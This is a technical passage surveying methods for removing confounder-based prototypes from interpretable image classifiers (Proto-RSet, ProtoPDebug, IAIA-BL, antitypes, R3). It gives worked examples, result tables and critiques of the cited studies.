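Nauta and colleagues suggest refitting the last layer on a small set of images without the confounder, which other researchers had found to work for ordinary classifiers. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested this on medical data, using small sets in which every combination of label and confounder was equally common. Refitting could raise accuracy for the group on which the classifier had been least accurate, which might be malignant lesions with a patch. But the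 classifier, whose last layer can only reweight the features from the backbone, remained susceptible to the confounder.

### Proto-RSet: every good last layer at once

Refitting produces one new network per request. If the reviewer finds another bad prototype, someone has to refit again, and if the result is poor, it's not obvious whether different weights would have done better. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) introduces Proto-RSet, a method that describes all the good last layers in advance. To delete a prototype, it selects the last layers that give that prototype no weight.

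A Rashomon set is the set of all models whose loss is nearly as low as the best model's. Nobody can compute this set for a whole image classifier, because the backbone has too many weights and its loss is not convex. Donnelly and colleagues therefore train one ProtoPNet, fix its backbone and prototypes, and look only at the last layer.

Let w be the list of last-layer weights, L(w) the loss on the training images, and w* the list with the lowest loss. Close to w*, a quadratic function approximates the loss:

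L(w) ≈ L(w*) + ½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*)

H is the Hessian, a square table of the loss's second derivatives. Its diagonal entries give the curvature of the loss when one weight moves alone, and the other entries give the interaction between two weights that move together. The first-order term is zero because the slope of the loss is zero at its lowest point.

Next, someone has to decide how much loss is acceptable. Donnelly and colleagues normally allow 10% more than the minimum, so the limit θ is 1.1 × L(w*). The good last layers are then all the w for which

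½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*) ≤ θ − L(w*)

These points fill an ellipse around w* if there are two weights, or an ellipsoid if there are more. The ellipsoid is long in directions where the loss hardly rises, such as when one prototype's weight goes up and a near-duplicate's goes down.

A full ProtoPNet for birds has 400,000 weights connecting prototypes to classes, so its Hessian would have 160 billion entries and take up 640 gigabytes at four bytes each. Donnelly and colleagues avoid this by connecting each prototype only to its own class, which leaves 2,000 weights and a Hessian of 16 megabytes. (They give the two sizes as 5.12 terabytes and 128 megabytes, but those figures are in bits.) Deleting a prototype then requires setting only one weight to zero.

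The idea of the ellipsoid comes from Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, who worked with tabular data instead of images. They started with the quadratic approximation, then adjusted the ellipsoid by drawing sample models from it, computing their true loss, and penalizing any that exceeded the limit, so that nearly every model inside was within the limit. Proto-RSet uses the quadratic approximation without this adjustment.

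### A deletion worked by hand

Suppose a last layer has only two weights, the best values are (1, 1), and the Hessian is [[2, 1], [1, 2]]. If the first weight moves by a and the second by b, the added loss is

½ (2a² + 2ab + 2b²) = a² + ab + b²

Deleting the first prototype changes its weight from 1 to 0, so a is −1. The second weight can take whatever value works best.

| First weight | Second weight | Added loss |
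|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 3 |

Zeroing the first weight alone increases the loss by 1. Also raising the second weight to 1.5 reduces this increase to 0.75, the smallest possible with the first weight at zero. The deletion is therefore allowed only if the tolerance, θ − L(w*), is at least 0.75.

All the last layers without the first prototype lie on the line where the first weight is 0, so the prototype can be deleted only if that line crosses the ellipse. With a tolerance of 1, the line crosses it, and any second weight between 1 and 2 is acceptable. With a tolerance of 0.5, the line doesn't reach the ellipse, and the user gets a warning that the prototype cannot be deleted. With more prototypes, the line becomes a plane with one dimension fewer than the whole space. Where this plane cuts the ellipsoid, the cross-section is a lower-dimensional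 ellipsoid, so the user can delete the next prototype in the same way.

For a network of any size, the lowest possible added loss from deleting prototype j is

(w*ⱼ)² / (2 × (H⁻¹)ⱼⱼ)

where H⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian. In the example, the relevant entry of the inverse is 2/3, which gives 1 / (4/3), or 0.75 again.

The off-diagonal entry of the Hessian shows how well one prototype can replace the other. If it were 0 instead of 1, adjusting the second weight would not help, and the deletion would add the full 1 to the loss. If it were 1.9, the two prototypes would be near-duplicates, and deleting one would add less than 0.1 while the other's weight rose to 1.95. The two identical tern prototypes are an example, since one with double the weight can replace both.

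The last row of the table shows the risk of deleting several prototypes at once. Removing either prototype alone adds 0.75, but removing both adds 3, because neither remains to compensate for the loss of the other.

In real networks, these weight changes can be large. When Donnelly and colleagues deleted one prototype of the least auklet, the weight of another prototype of that species rose from 5.014 to 9.029. In a second example, the weight of a prototype that looked fairly different from the deleted one roughly doubled. A reviewer's approval of a prototype's picture remains valid after such an edit, but the reviewer would need to reassess how much that prototype matters.

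### Keeping a prototype, or finding new ones

A user can also ask that a good prototype keep a weight of at least some value α. The last layers that satisfy this lie on one side of a plane, and the part of an ellipsoid on one side of a plane is not itself an ellipsoid. Proto-RSet therefore applies all deletions first, then searches for the point with the lowest approximate loss that meets every minimum weight, and checks whether that point is within the tolerance.

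If no last layer meets all the demands, the user can have the program add random latent patches from the training images as candidate prototypes, recompute the ellipsoid and reapply the demands. The candidates are already real patches, so they need no projection, but someone has to inspect them like any other prototypes.

### Tests on random deletions

Donnelly and colleagues trained 18 reference networks, using six backbones on each of three datasets (birds, cars and dogs). Computing the ellipsoid took less than 20 minutes for each network. They then deleted up to 100 randomly chosen prototypes from each network, one at a time.

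With Proto-RSet, test accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly, and no deletion took more than a few seconds. Plain zeroing was faster but lost accuracy. According to the paper's text, strict removal with a refit also kept accuracy, but according to the graph's caption, it was the penalised refit that did. Either way, someone who can wait for a refit after each deletion doesn't need Proto-RSet's ellipsoid to keep the network accurate.

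Another problem with the penalised refit was that its deletions did not last. Donnelly and colleagues added up the absolute weights of all the prototypes they had supposedly removed. The total stayed at about zero for Proto-RSet and for plain zeroing, but after penalised refits it grew with the number of deletions.

The two-weight example shows why. Suppose the penalty is λ times the absolute value of the first weight. If the second weight always takes its best value, moving the first weight from 1 to 1 + a adds 0.75a² to the loss. At zero, where a is −1, the loss falls at a rate of 1.5 as the weight rises, so the weight stays at zero only if λ is at least 1.5. With a λ of 0.3, it settles at 0.8, and the deleted prototype regains most of its influence. The more useful a prototype is on the training data, the larger the penalty has to be, so a strong confounder is the most likely to return.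 Printing the weights after a penalised refit shows whether this has happened.

Random deletions are an easy test in one respect, because a random prototype is often one of several with similar functions. But the prototypes people want to remove may include the ones the network depends on most.

### Tests with people

The user study was closer to real debugging. Donnelly and colleagues added a coloured square, a fifth as wide and high as the picture, to every training photograph of the first 100 CUB species. Each species had its own colour, and the square's position was random in each photograph. The validation photographs had no squares. The researchers trained many ProtoPNets on this set and chose one with a large gap between training and validation accuracy, which suggested that it depended on the squares. They judged that 27 of its 1,509 prototypes clearly represented a square and nothing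 else.

They asked people on Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants, to remove such prototypes through a simple interface. Fifty-one people finished, but the researchers rejected 20 who had either found two or fewer of the 27 or deleted more than two prototypes from photographs without a square. On average, the remaining 31 removed 80.8 prototypes and took 33.6 minutes, including the time they spent looking.

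The researchers then ran three other methods using each participant's list of deletions. One of them, Bontempelli and colleagues' ProtoPDebug, retrains the network with a penalty for matching forbidden patches. The table shows averages ± standard deviations.

| Method | Computing time (minutes) | Change in validation accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Zeroing only | 0.0 | −6.4 ± 2.9 |
| Penalised refit | 8.4 ± 0.2 | −0.6 ± 0.6 |
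| Proto-RSet | 2.1 ± 1.3 | −0.5 ± 0.7 |
| ProtoPDebug | 93.7 ± 52.4 | +0.8 ± 10.4 |

Donnelly and colleagues emphasize that Proto-RSet needed about a fiftieth of ProtoPDebug's time. If anything, this understates Proto-RSet's speed advantage, because its 2.1 minutes cover every update during a session, while the other figures cover a single run. But ProtoPDebug also changes the backbone and can learn new prototypes, so the two methods are not doing the same task. Its average gain of 0.8 points is also too small to mean much when the spread is 10.4. The penalised refit is a fairer comparison. It took four times as long as Proto-RSet and was practically as accurate. The study did not include the strict refit, which would also have kept the deleted weights at zero.

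Participants removed three times as many prototypes as the researchers had thought clearly faulty. Given the rule for excluding participants, nearly all of the extra ones must have come from photographs with squares, but many may also have shown part of a bird. That could be why zeroing alone lowered accuracy by 6.4 points on photographs without squares. Another possible reason is that a square prototype gives a moderate score to almost any picture, so deleting it lowers its class's score by a fairly constant amount. A refit can correct for that by raising other weights.

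None of the quick methods made the network better at recognizing birds in photographs without the squares. The deletions removed the wrong reasons from the explanation, but the backbone had still been trained on photographs in which the squares revealed the correct class.

### Skin lesions, and a warning worth heeding

In a more realistic case, Donnelly and colleagues trained a ProtoPNet on HAM10000, a set of 11,720 skin lesion images in seven categories. The network had 21 distinct prototypes, and they judged that 10 of these either did not focus on the lesion or duplicated another prototype. Proto-RSet allowed them to delete nine, leaving 12, and test accuracy rose from 70.4% to 71.0%.

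When they tried to delete the tenth prototype, Proto-RSet reported that no good last layer existed without it. They removed it by hand anyway, recomputed the ellipsoid and repeated the other nine deletions. Accuracy fell to 57.9%.

The researchers solved the problem by adding 25 random patches as candidate prototypes. Nine of these mostly showed background, so the researchers deleted them along with all ten of the original suspects. The resulting network had 27 prototypes and the same test accuracy as the original. The tenth prototype had therefore been indispensable only among the 21 that training happened to produce.

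The researchers describe this as refinement by non-experts, and no dermatologist judged which prototypes made medical sense. The fall to 57.9% shows that the tenth prototype carried information that helped predict the labels, but not that this information came from the lesion. The test images belong to the same collection as the training images, so a confounder present throughout the collection would have produced the same fall.

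### How far the guarantee goes

Donnelly and colleagues write that Proto-RSet guarantees that deleted prototypes stay deleted and that the network stays accurate. The first guarantee holds by construction, but the second holds only with several qualifications.

The method limits only an approximation of the loss on the training images. This quadratic approximation is reliable near the best weights, but when a weight moves far from its best value, say from 5 to 9, the true loss could be higher or lower than the formula predicts. A "proof" that no good last layer exists without some prototype relies on the same approximation, so it could be wrong too. The true loss of a proposed last layer is easy to check, because computing it takes one pass over the stored similarity scores. Accuracy on new images has to be measured on a separate set of images.

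A more serious problem arises when the training data contain the confounder. If every training photograph of a species has an orange square, the square helps the network identify that species in training, and deleting the prototype that detects it will raise the training loss. The plane may then miss the ellipsoid, in which case the method treats the prototype as essential. The tolerance makes this worse because it is a percentage of the lowest loss. At 10%, a network with a loss of 0.5 has a margin of 0.05, while one whose loss has fallen to 0.02 because it relies on the squares has a margin of only 0.002. Donnelly and colleagues raised the tolerance to 20% in the user study for this reason, but they knew that the data were confounded because they had added the squares themselves.

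When two prototypes represent the same confounder, Proto-RSet can delete one and leave the network about as dependent on the confounder as before. In the two-weight example with an off-diagonal entry of 1.9, deleting the first prototype adds about 0.1 to the loss and deleting both adds 3.9. With a tolerance of 1, Proto-RSet would allow the first deletion, nearly double the weight of the second prototype, and then reject the second deletion. The reviewer could take that rejection as a reason to keep the second prototype.

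A warning should therefore prompt an investigation. It means that the prototype supplies information that helps predict the training labels and that the other prototypes can't replace. That information could come from the border of a melanoma or from the ruler beside it. If images without the suspected confounder are available, one could compute the loss and the Hessian on those instead, since the mathematics works for any set of labelled images, but the result of Le, Schlötterer and Seifert is a reason not to expect too much from this.

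Even after a successful deletion, the remaining prototypes may still respond to the confounder. One participant found all 27 of the clear cases, but the resulting network from Proto-RSet still had seven prototypes whose boxes lay mostly on a square. The participant had overlooked these and could have deleted them too. Other prototypes may display a wing but also respond to a square next to it, because a latent patch can depend on pixels far outside the box, and checking for zero weights and sensible pictures would not reveal this.

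The user study measured accuracy on birds without squares, so it doesn't show whether a square of the wrong colour could still change the label after the repair. Pasting the squares into images where they don't belong would test this, as it did with the coloured patches in the skin lesion images.

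## Retraining the network to avoid forbidden prototypes

Deleting a faulty prototype is enough only if the network has good ones left, and Bontempelli and colleagues found that it may not. They trained a ProtoPNet with two prototypes per class on bird photographs marked with coloured squares, and both prototypes for one species responded to the square. When they added a loss that kept the two apart, one responded to the square and the other to something useless. The square was enough to classify the training photographs, so training did little to make the network learn anything else.

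Such a network has to learn new prototypes. If it were retrained on the same photographs, it would probably learn the square again, so the training loss has to discourage prototypes that match the square. Researchers have done this by marking the pixels a network should ignore, or by listing things its prototypes must not match.

### Penalizing the use of marked pixels

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, worked with ordinary neural networks. A person marks the pixels that should not matter, and training minimizes

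loss = cross-entropy + λ × Σ (A × G)², summed over all pixels of all training pictures

where A is 1 for a marked pixel and 0 for any other. G is the gradient, the rate at which the network's output changes as the pixel gets brighter. (The output here is the sum of the logarithms of the class probabilities, and the full loss also has a small penalty on large weights.) A picture without marks adds nothing to the second term, so nobody has to mark them all. Ross and colleagues chose to shrink the gradients of irrelevant pixels because nobody knows in advance how large the gradients of relevant ones should be.

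They tested this on handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. In the training pictures, the shade of the square was 255 − 25 × the digit, so a 3 always came with a shade of 180. In the test pictures, the shade was random. An ordinary network got 99.6% of the training pictures right but only 55% of the test pictures, compared with 96% when it learned from digits without squares. With the squares marked, the network recovered that 96% accuracy.

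The number of marked pictures this takes depends on how training uses them. In a simpler task, where either of two rules gave the right answer, Ross and colleagues needed about 1,000 marked pictures, or 5% of the data, to switch a network from one rule to the other. When they included marked pictures in every training batch, 50 were enough.

A gradient measures only the effect of a very small change. A network can have a gradient near zero at a pixel and still change its output if the pixel goes from black to white, so a network with a low penalty may still use the marked area.

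### Masks for breast tumours

In *IAIA-BL*, Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to a prototype network by penalizing the activation map instead of the gradient. They had first trained an ordinary ProtoPNet to classify the margins of breast tumours. Its validation accuracy was high, but some of its prototypes for spiculated (spiky) margins showed healthy tissue.

A radiologist then marked the relevant part of the margin in 30 images. For each marked image, the fine-annotation loss is

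Σ ‖m × activation map‖ over the prototypes of the image's class + Σ ‖activation map‖ over all other prototypes

where m is 0 inside the marked region and 1 outside it, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared values. Suppose a prototype scores 6 at one place inside the region, 4 and 3 at two places outside it, and 0 elsewhere. If the image belongs to the prototype's class, the penalty is √(4² + 3²), or 5. If it belongs to another class, the 6 counts too, and the penalty is 7.8. For images without a detailed mask, the loss penalizes activation outside the tumour as a whole, which takes only a rough outline. Each training batch combined 75 images of this sort with 10 detailed ones.

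On 78 test images, IAIA-BL scored 0.95 for margin type, compared with 0.91 for ProtoPNet and 0.95 for an ordinary VGG-16, on the scale where 0.5 is chance. The confidence intervals overlap. The masks probably did not cause the gain over ProtoPNet, because Barnett and colleagues also changed the similarity score to average the nine best grid cells instead of taking the single best. When they tried different settings, some networks without the fine-annotation loss were among the most accurate, and doubling the loss's multiplier lowered accuracy. The masks did improve the location of the matches, as measured by activation precision.

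Moffett, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, tested the same network on images from Emory University and iCAD, a company that sells mammography software. The original images came from Duke University.

| | Duke | Emory | iCAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin score, IAIA-BL | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Margin score, ProtoPNet | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
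| Activation precision, IAIA-BL | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Activation precision, ProtoPNet | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.55 |

IAIA-BL kept its matches on the tumour at every site, but its margin scores fell as much as those of the network trained without masks. Part of the drop may come from the labels, since one radiologist labelled all the Duke margins and several others labelled the rest. For malignancy, which biopsies confirmed, IAIA-BL's score fell from 0.84 to 0.74 at Emory and ProtoPNet's fell from 0.88 to 0.69, again with overlapping confidence intervals.

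The high activation precision is not enough to rule out background confounders as the explanation for the drop, though Moffett and colleagues conclude that it is. IAIA-BL uses VGG-16 without its last max-pooling layer, which gives each grid cell a receptive field 196 pixels wide in a 224-pixel image. A match can therefore peak on the tumour and still depend on tissue far outside it, and a penalty on the activation map does not prevent this. The Emory figure is also inflated because radiologists there drew looser boxes around the tumours, which leaves less area outside to count as a mistake.

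Masks also take a lot of work to make. IAIA-BL needed only a few detailed ones (Moffett and colleagues count 15, not 30), but a specialist had to draw each of them, and someone had to outline every tumour. Each mask applies to only one image. Bontempelli and colleagues point out that an outline separating a bird from the sky in one photograph gives the network no information about where the sky is in the next.

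### ProtoPDebug: banning what a prototype matched

If a blue square is irrelevant in one photograph, it is irrelevant in all of them. ProtoPDebug, Bontempelli and colleagues' method, therefore asks people to judge what a prototype responds to, not which pixels of an image matter. A session goes in rounds:

1. For every prototype, the program shows the training images that activate it most, usually five or ten, with the matching area highlighted.
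2. If the area shows a confounder, the user rejects it. The program cuts out the box that contains 95% of the activation, passes it through the backbone and stores the result in a list of forbidden concepts.
3. If the area shows something particularly good, the user can add its cut-out to a list of valid concepts.
4. The program retrains the network with both lists, and the next round begins. The session ends when the user finds no more confounders.

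The user also decides which classes a ban covers. Snow might be a fair reason to label a picture "winter" but a bad reason to label it "wolf", so the user can forbid it for the wolf class alone. Text that a scanner adds to an image is never a good reason for a classification, so the user can forbid it for every class.

Passing a cut-out through the backbone by itself can produce a stored vector that differs from the latent patch the prototype matched, because in the full photograph that patch may have depended on a much larger area. The ban may therefore be somewhat inaccurate.

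### The forgetting and remembering losses

Retraining minimizes the usual ProtoPNet loss plus two new terms:

forgetting = (1/v) Σ max act(p, f), with the maximum taken over the prototypes p and the forbidden concepts f of each class

remembering = −(1/v) Σ min act(p, c), with the minimum taken over the prototypes p and the valid concepts c of each class

total = ProtoPNet loss + λ₁ × forgetting + λ₂ × remembering

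The sums run over the v classes, and act is ProtoPNet's similarity formula, ln((d + 1) / (d + ε)), applied to a prototype and a stored concept.

Suppose a prototype lies at a squared distance of 0.05 from the forbidden blue square. With ε at 0.0001, its activation on the square is 3.0. If training moves the prototype to a squared distance of 1, the activation falls to 0.69. The push away from the square is strongest when the prototype is close to it. Raising the squared distance by 0.01 lowers the activation by 0.17 from a starting point of 0.05, but by only 0.005 from a starting point of 1.

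In their bird tests, Bontempelli and colleagues set λ₁ to 100. With five classes, raising the squared distance between a prototype and a forbidden concept from 0.05 to 1 lowers the total loss by 47. Random guessing among five classes gives a cross-entropy of only 1.6, so training will reduce accuracy a lot, if necessary, to move a prototype away from a forbidden concept.

The remembering loss keeps the network from losing good prototypes while it avoids bad ones. When a class has several valid concepts, the loss also favours prototype collapse, because it is lowest when every prototype is close to every valid concept. If one prototype matches an approved head and another an approved wing, the minimum in the loss formula falls on a mismatched pair, such as the head prototype and the wing, and training pulls the two together. Bontempelli and colleagues left this loss out of their bird tests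 and gave it a small weight in a later test on X-rays.

Two of their other choices affect how to read the results. They kept the pretrained backbone fixed so that training would change the prototypes instead. They also switched off projection, because it tended to move prototypes closer to the confounders and would have put ordinary ProtoPNet at an unfair disadvantage. Without projection, the prototypes don't coincide with real latent patches, so a user sees only the areas that match them best.

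### Three corrections against a full set of masks

Bontempelli and colleagues first tested the losses on five CUB species. They added a coloured square at a random position to every training photograph of three of the species, using a different colour for each species, and left the test photographs clean. ProtoPDebug received three forbidden cut-outs, one per colour. IAIA-BL received masks for three photographs, or for 5%, 20% or 100% of the training set.

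The measure of performance was F1, which combines the share of a class's predictions that are right with the share of its pictures that the network finds, and is 1 for a perfect classifier. All the networks scored close to 1 on the training photographs. On the test photographs, IAIA-BL with three masks did no better than an ordinary ProtoPNet. More masks helped, but even with all of them IAIA-BL scored lower than a ProtoPNet trained on photographs without squares. ProtoPDebug, with its three corrections, matched the ProtoPNet trained without squares.

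The comparison favoured IAIA-BL in one way, because the researchers used the test set to choose the multiplier for its loss. But identical squares suit ProtoPDebug especially well, since one cut-out represents every square of that colour, while sky and foliage vary much more.

### Natural backgrounds, judged by laypeople

For a more realistic test, Bontempelli and colleagues looked for species that a ProtoPNet recognizes partly by their surroundings. They cut the birds out of the test photographs and pasted them onto the backgrounds of other species. They trained one network on whole photographs and another on birds without backgrounds, and picked the 20 species for which the two networks differed most on the altered pictures. They trained new networks on these 20 and debugged the five worst cases.

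In each round, ten people from Prolific looked at highlighted patches and decided whether each covered part of the bird or only background. A patch went onto the forbidden list if at least 80% of them called it background. They took 6 seconds per image on average and agreed with each other 96% of the time. They judged 19 of 97 patches to be background in the first round, 6 of 74 in the second, and 3 of 78 in the third. In the third round, every prototype passed because its strongest match was on a bird.

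The table shows the F1 score for each species and the activation precision of its two prototypes, weighted toward the pixels with the highest activation.

| Species | F1 before | F1 after | Activation precision before | Activation precision after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-footed albatross | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.84, 0.84 |
| Yellow-bellied flycatcher | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.73, 0.48 | 0.94, 0.95 |
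| Green violetear | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.27, 0.93 | 0.89, 0.89 |
| Seaside sparrow | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.79, 0.79 | 0.95, 0.95 |
| Cliff swallow | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.85, 0.86 | 0.89, 0.89 |
| Average | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.90 |

(The averages are the published ones. The ten "before" values for activation precision actually average 0.72.)

Two species, each of which started with a prototype largely off the bird, account for four fifths of the gain in F1. The seaside sparrow's prototypes also moved onto the bird, but its F1 hardly changed, so correcting a prototype's location does not necessarily make it useful. For four of the species, the two prototypes have identical activation precision after debugging, which suggests that they may have become copies of each other. Neither the users' task nor the forgetting loss would discourage such duplication.

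There were only ten prototypes to judge. At 6 seconds per patch, one person could judge the 97 patches of the first round in about 10 minutes. With the same number of patches per prototype, the 2,000 prototypes of a full bird network would take one person about 32 hours per round. The total working time would be higher if ten people voted on each patch.

### COVID X-rays

Bontempelli and colleagues also trained a ProtoPNet to distinguish chest X-rays of COVID patients from X-rays showing no disease. The training and test images came from different collections, so a confounder such as the text printed by one hospital's equipment would not help the network on the test images. The researchers themselves judged the prototypes and rejected only those with obvious faults, such as matches outside the body or on an elbow.

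F1 rose from 0.26 to 0.54 over the session. It would have ended at 0.40 without the remembering loss in the last two rounds. This difference is the best evidence that the loss helps.

A classifier could get close to these figures without looking at the X-rays. The test set had 597 positive and 1,147 negative images. If F1 is averaged over the two classes, as it was in the test with coloured squares, calling every image positive gives 0.26. The original network, which called too many images positive, had the same score. Labelling each image by coin toss gives about 0.49. If F1 is for the positive class alone, calling every image positive gives 0.51. Under either definition, the debugged network did only slightly better than a classifier that ignores its input. The corrections removed some misleading evidence, but the network had learned little useful evidence to replace it.

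### Repelling prototypes with antitypes

Gerstenberger and colleagues developed a similar method and tried it on all 200 bird species. When a user rejects a prototype, the program stores a copy of its vector as an "antitype", which then repels prototypes during retraining. The added loss is

repulsion = max ln((d + 1) / (d + ε)) / (−ln ε)

where d is the squared distance between a prototype and an antitype, and the maximum picks out the closest pair. Dividing by −ln ε scales the loss so that it is 1 when the two coincide. With ε at 0.0001, it is 0.33 at a squared distance of 0.05 and 0.08 at a distance of 1.

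An antitype is the exact vector that the prototype held, so this method avoids the problem of passing a cut-out through the backbone without its surroundings. However, a new antitype sits exactly on top of the prototype it came from, where the loss is at its peak and its slope is zero. The repulsion can't start until another part of the loss moves the prototype slightly, but it is then very strong.

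Each round begins with projection, so that the user sees real patches. The program then adds the prototypes the user rejects to the antitypes and retrains the network with the backbone fixed. Gerstenberger and colleagues used only a simulated user, who rejects every prototype whose displayed patch lies completely outside the bird's outline.

In the original networks, between 157 and 251 of the 2,000 prototypes failed this test. After one round of retraining, between 38 and 77 prototypes were outside the bird, and none of them showed a patch that the user had already rejected. After five rounds, no prototypes were outside the bird. Retraining also improved prototypes that had been only partly on the bird, and the number with at least 75% of their patch on the bird rose from 1,077 to 1,583. Masking, which sets the weights of the faulty prototypes to zero, does not move the other prototypes.

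| | Accuracy before refitting the last layer | Accuracy after refitting |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | – | 0.778 |
| Masking | 0.770 | 0.776 |
| Antitypes, one round | 0.732 | 0.745 |
| Antitypes, five rounds | 0.739 | 0.749 |

Masking barely reduced accuracy, while the antitypes reduced it by about 3 points. Gerstenberger and colleagues suggest that this is because the antitypes exclude larger areas of the latent space, and so more of the background information.

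They estimate the effort at about 350 clicks, far less work than outlining the bird in every training photograph. But this counts only the rejections, and a real user would also have to look at the acceptable prototypes. Five rounds with 2,000 prototypes each make 10,000 pictures, which would take nearly 17 hours at 6 seconds per picture. The simulation also assumes that the enlarged heat map is accurate, so some antitypes may have repelled prototypes from useful features.

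### New confounders in place of old ones

A ban covers only the prototypes someone has already found, so the network can still learn other unwanted ones. In the test with coloured squares, ProtoPDebug avoided the squares but occasionally learned a prototype of water, which was not on the forbidden list. In the test with natural backgrounds, the network learned a prototype of the sea for the albatross after the users' first corrections. Gerstenberger and colleagues' networks had the same problem on a larger scale, with 38 to 77 new background prototypes.

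In other kinds of networks too, reducing reliance on one shortcut increases reliance on another, which *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) describes as the Whac-a-Mole effect. If sky and sea both tend to appear with a species in the training photographs, banning sky makes the network rely more on sea. All the prototypes therefore need to be inspected again after each round of retraining.

A banned confounder can also return. Donnelly and colleagues gave ProtoPDebug the corrections of a participant in their user study who had found all the clear cases. After retraining, 21 prototypes, or 6.3% of those in use, still lay mostly on a coloured square, compared with seven after Proto-RSet. Rejecting the 21 and retraining for another hour or two might remove them, but this isn't guaranteed, because the forgetting loss is a penalty that a strong enough confounder can outweigh. A prototype can also move far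 enough from one stored square to avoid most of the penalty and still respond to squares in other surroundings.

Ross and colleagues saw a similar relapse with ordinary networks. They trained a network, marked the pixels it relied on most, trained another that had to avoid those pixels, and repeated the process. The second network no longer depended on the grey squares and was as accurate as one trained on ordinary digits. But by the last repetition, some predictions depended on the squares again, even though the network still had to avoid the pixels marked earlier.

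### Testing without the confounder

None of this would show up in a test set that contains the same confounders as the training data. On such a test set, a repair can even seem to make the network worse, because it removes a cue that helps predict the correct class there.

CUB's test photographs come from the same source as its training photographs, so gulls appear by the sea in both, and habitat can help a network identify them. Antitypes may have lowered accuracy by 3 points because they removed knowledge about habitat, which may be the goal. Masking may have kept its accuracy because the remaining prototypes still relied on habitat. Antitypes could be more accurate than masking on birds against unfamiliar backgrounds, but Gerstenberger and colleagues did not test this.

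A better test set breaks the link between the class and the confounder while changing as little else as possible. Bontempelli and colleagues do this for backgrounds by pasting birds onto different ones. Images from a new hospital are less informative about any particular confounder, because the patients, machines and labelers all change at once, as they did for IAIA-BL.

Some datasets already contain images that break the link between class and confounder, such as waterbirds photographed over land. These images are usually rare, so a network can have good average accuracy and still do poorly on them. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) therefore reports worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination of class and confounder the network handles worst. The paper studies concept bottleneck models, which predict from a list of named concepts,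 but the measure applies equally well to prototypes.

Clean pictures also matter for choosing the multipliers. If someone chooses the strength of the forgetting loss by the network's accuracy on confounded validation pictures, the value with the highest accuracy will often be close to zero. When no clean pictures are available, Ross and colleagues recommend raising the multiplier until the penalty and the cross-entropy are about equally large. In their tests, a multiplier ten times too large or too small made little difference.

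## Replacing, splitting and relabelling prototypes

If a person bans a prototype, training has to find a replacement, which may be no better. Someone who knows what a prototype should show can instead rate prototypes, so that a program moves them towards patches that people approve of. They can also split a prototype that mixes two things, correct the meaning attached to a prototype, or write a new one.

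### Turning ratings into a reward

Li, Netzorg and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Prototypical Visual Explanations with Reward Reweighing, Reselection, and Retraining*, introduced R3, which uses ratings to repair a trained ProtoPNet. Workers on Mechanical Turk looked at bird photographs with a prototype's heat map laid over them and rated each from 1 to 5. The rating depended mainly on how much the highlighted area overlapped the bird, but workers could add or subtract a point for how characteristic the highlighted part was. Six workers rated each of the 700 pictures, and Li and colleagues averaged their ratings.

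Li and colleagues used 500 of them to train a reward model, a separate network that takes a photograph and a heat map and outputs a reward between 0 and 1. Five hundred examples are very few for training an image network, so they trained it on comparisons between pairs of rated pictures. The 500 pictures make almost 125,000 pairs. They left out pairs whose ratings differed by less than half a point and used 49,000.

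The Bradley-Terry formula, a standard model of pairwise comparisons, turns two rewards into a prediction:

probability that people prefer A to B = e^(reward of A) / (e^(reward of A) + e^(reward of B))

If A has a reward of 0.8 and B has 0.3, the probability is 62%. Training raises this probability for whichever picture people rated higher. Because two rewards can't differ by more than 1, the formula never gives more than 73%, even for an obvious choice. The order of the rewards is therefore more informative than the probabilities.

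The reward model correctly ranked the two pictures in 90.1% of the pairs made from the other 200 ratings. These 14,000 test pairs come from only 200 pictures. They probably also leave out pairs with similar ratings, in which case the model would do worse on pairs chosen at random.

### Moving some prototypes and replacing others

R3 repairs a prototype if its average reward on the training photographs of its class is low. The milder repair, reweighing, shifts the prototype's vector to maximize

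Σ reward / (100 × d + 1), summed over the training photographs of the class

where d is the squared distance from the prototype to the nearest latent patch of a photograph. Suppose there are two photographs, whose nearest patches lie on opposite sides of the prototype, each at a squared distance of 0.02. One patch shows a head and has a reward of 0.8, and the other shows a branch and has a reward of 0.2. The sum is 0.33. With the rewards held fixed, moving the prototype onto the head raises it to 0.82, while moving it onto the branch lowers it to 0.29.

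Reweighing can only move a prototype towards the patches already closest to it. If the prototype responds to sky, the closest patch in most photographs will also be sky, so there is no better patch to move it towards. For prototypes with very low rewards, R3 therefore uses reselection. The program draws random latent patches from the class's training photographs until it finds one that has a high enough average reward and isn't used by another prototype. Proto-RSet draws patches in a similar way when it needs new candidates. Li and colleagues found that random drawing gave more varied prototypes than searching for the patches with the highest rewards. Reselection also replaces prototypes that duplicate another of the same class. In a VGG-19 network with ten prototypes per class, the program replaced 384 of the 2,000 prototypes and reweighed 644.

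At this point the backbone and the last layer are still fitted to the old prototypes, so accuracy drops sharply. The final step is to retrain the whole network with ProtoPNet's ordinary loss. The table shows the results on CUB. Activation precision is the weighted version that Bontempelli and colleagues used.

| Backbone (prototypes per class) | Accuracy before (%) | After the updates (%) | After retraining (%) | Activation precision before (%) | After retraining (%) |
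|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 (5) | 76.3 | 62.8 | 77.8 | 70.3 | 86.6 |
| VGG-19 (10) | 77.6 | 50.4 | 79.6 | 63.1 | 81.6 |
| ResNet-34 (10) | 78.7 | 58.1 | 80.2 | 85.6 | 92.2 |
| ResNet-50 (10) | 78.5 | 56.4 | 80.3 | 71.5 | 83.5 |
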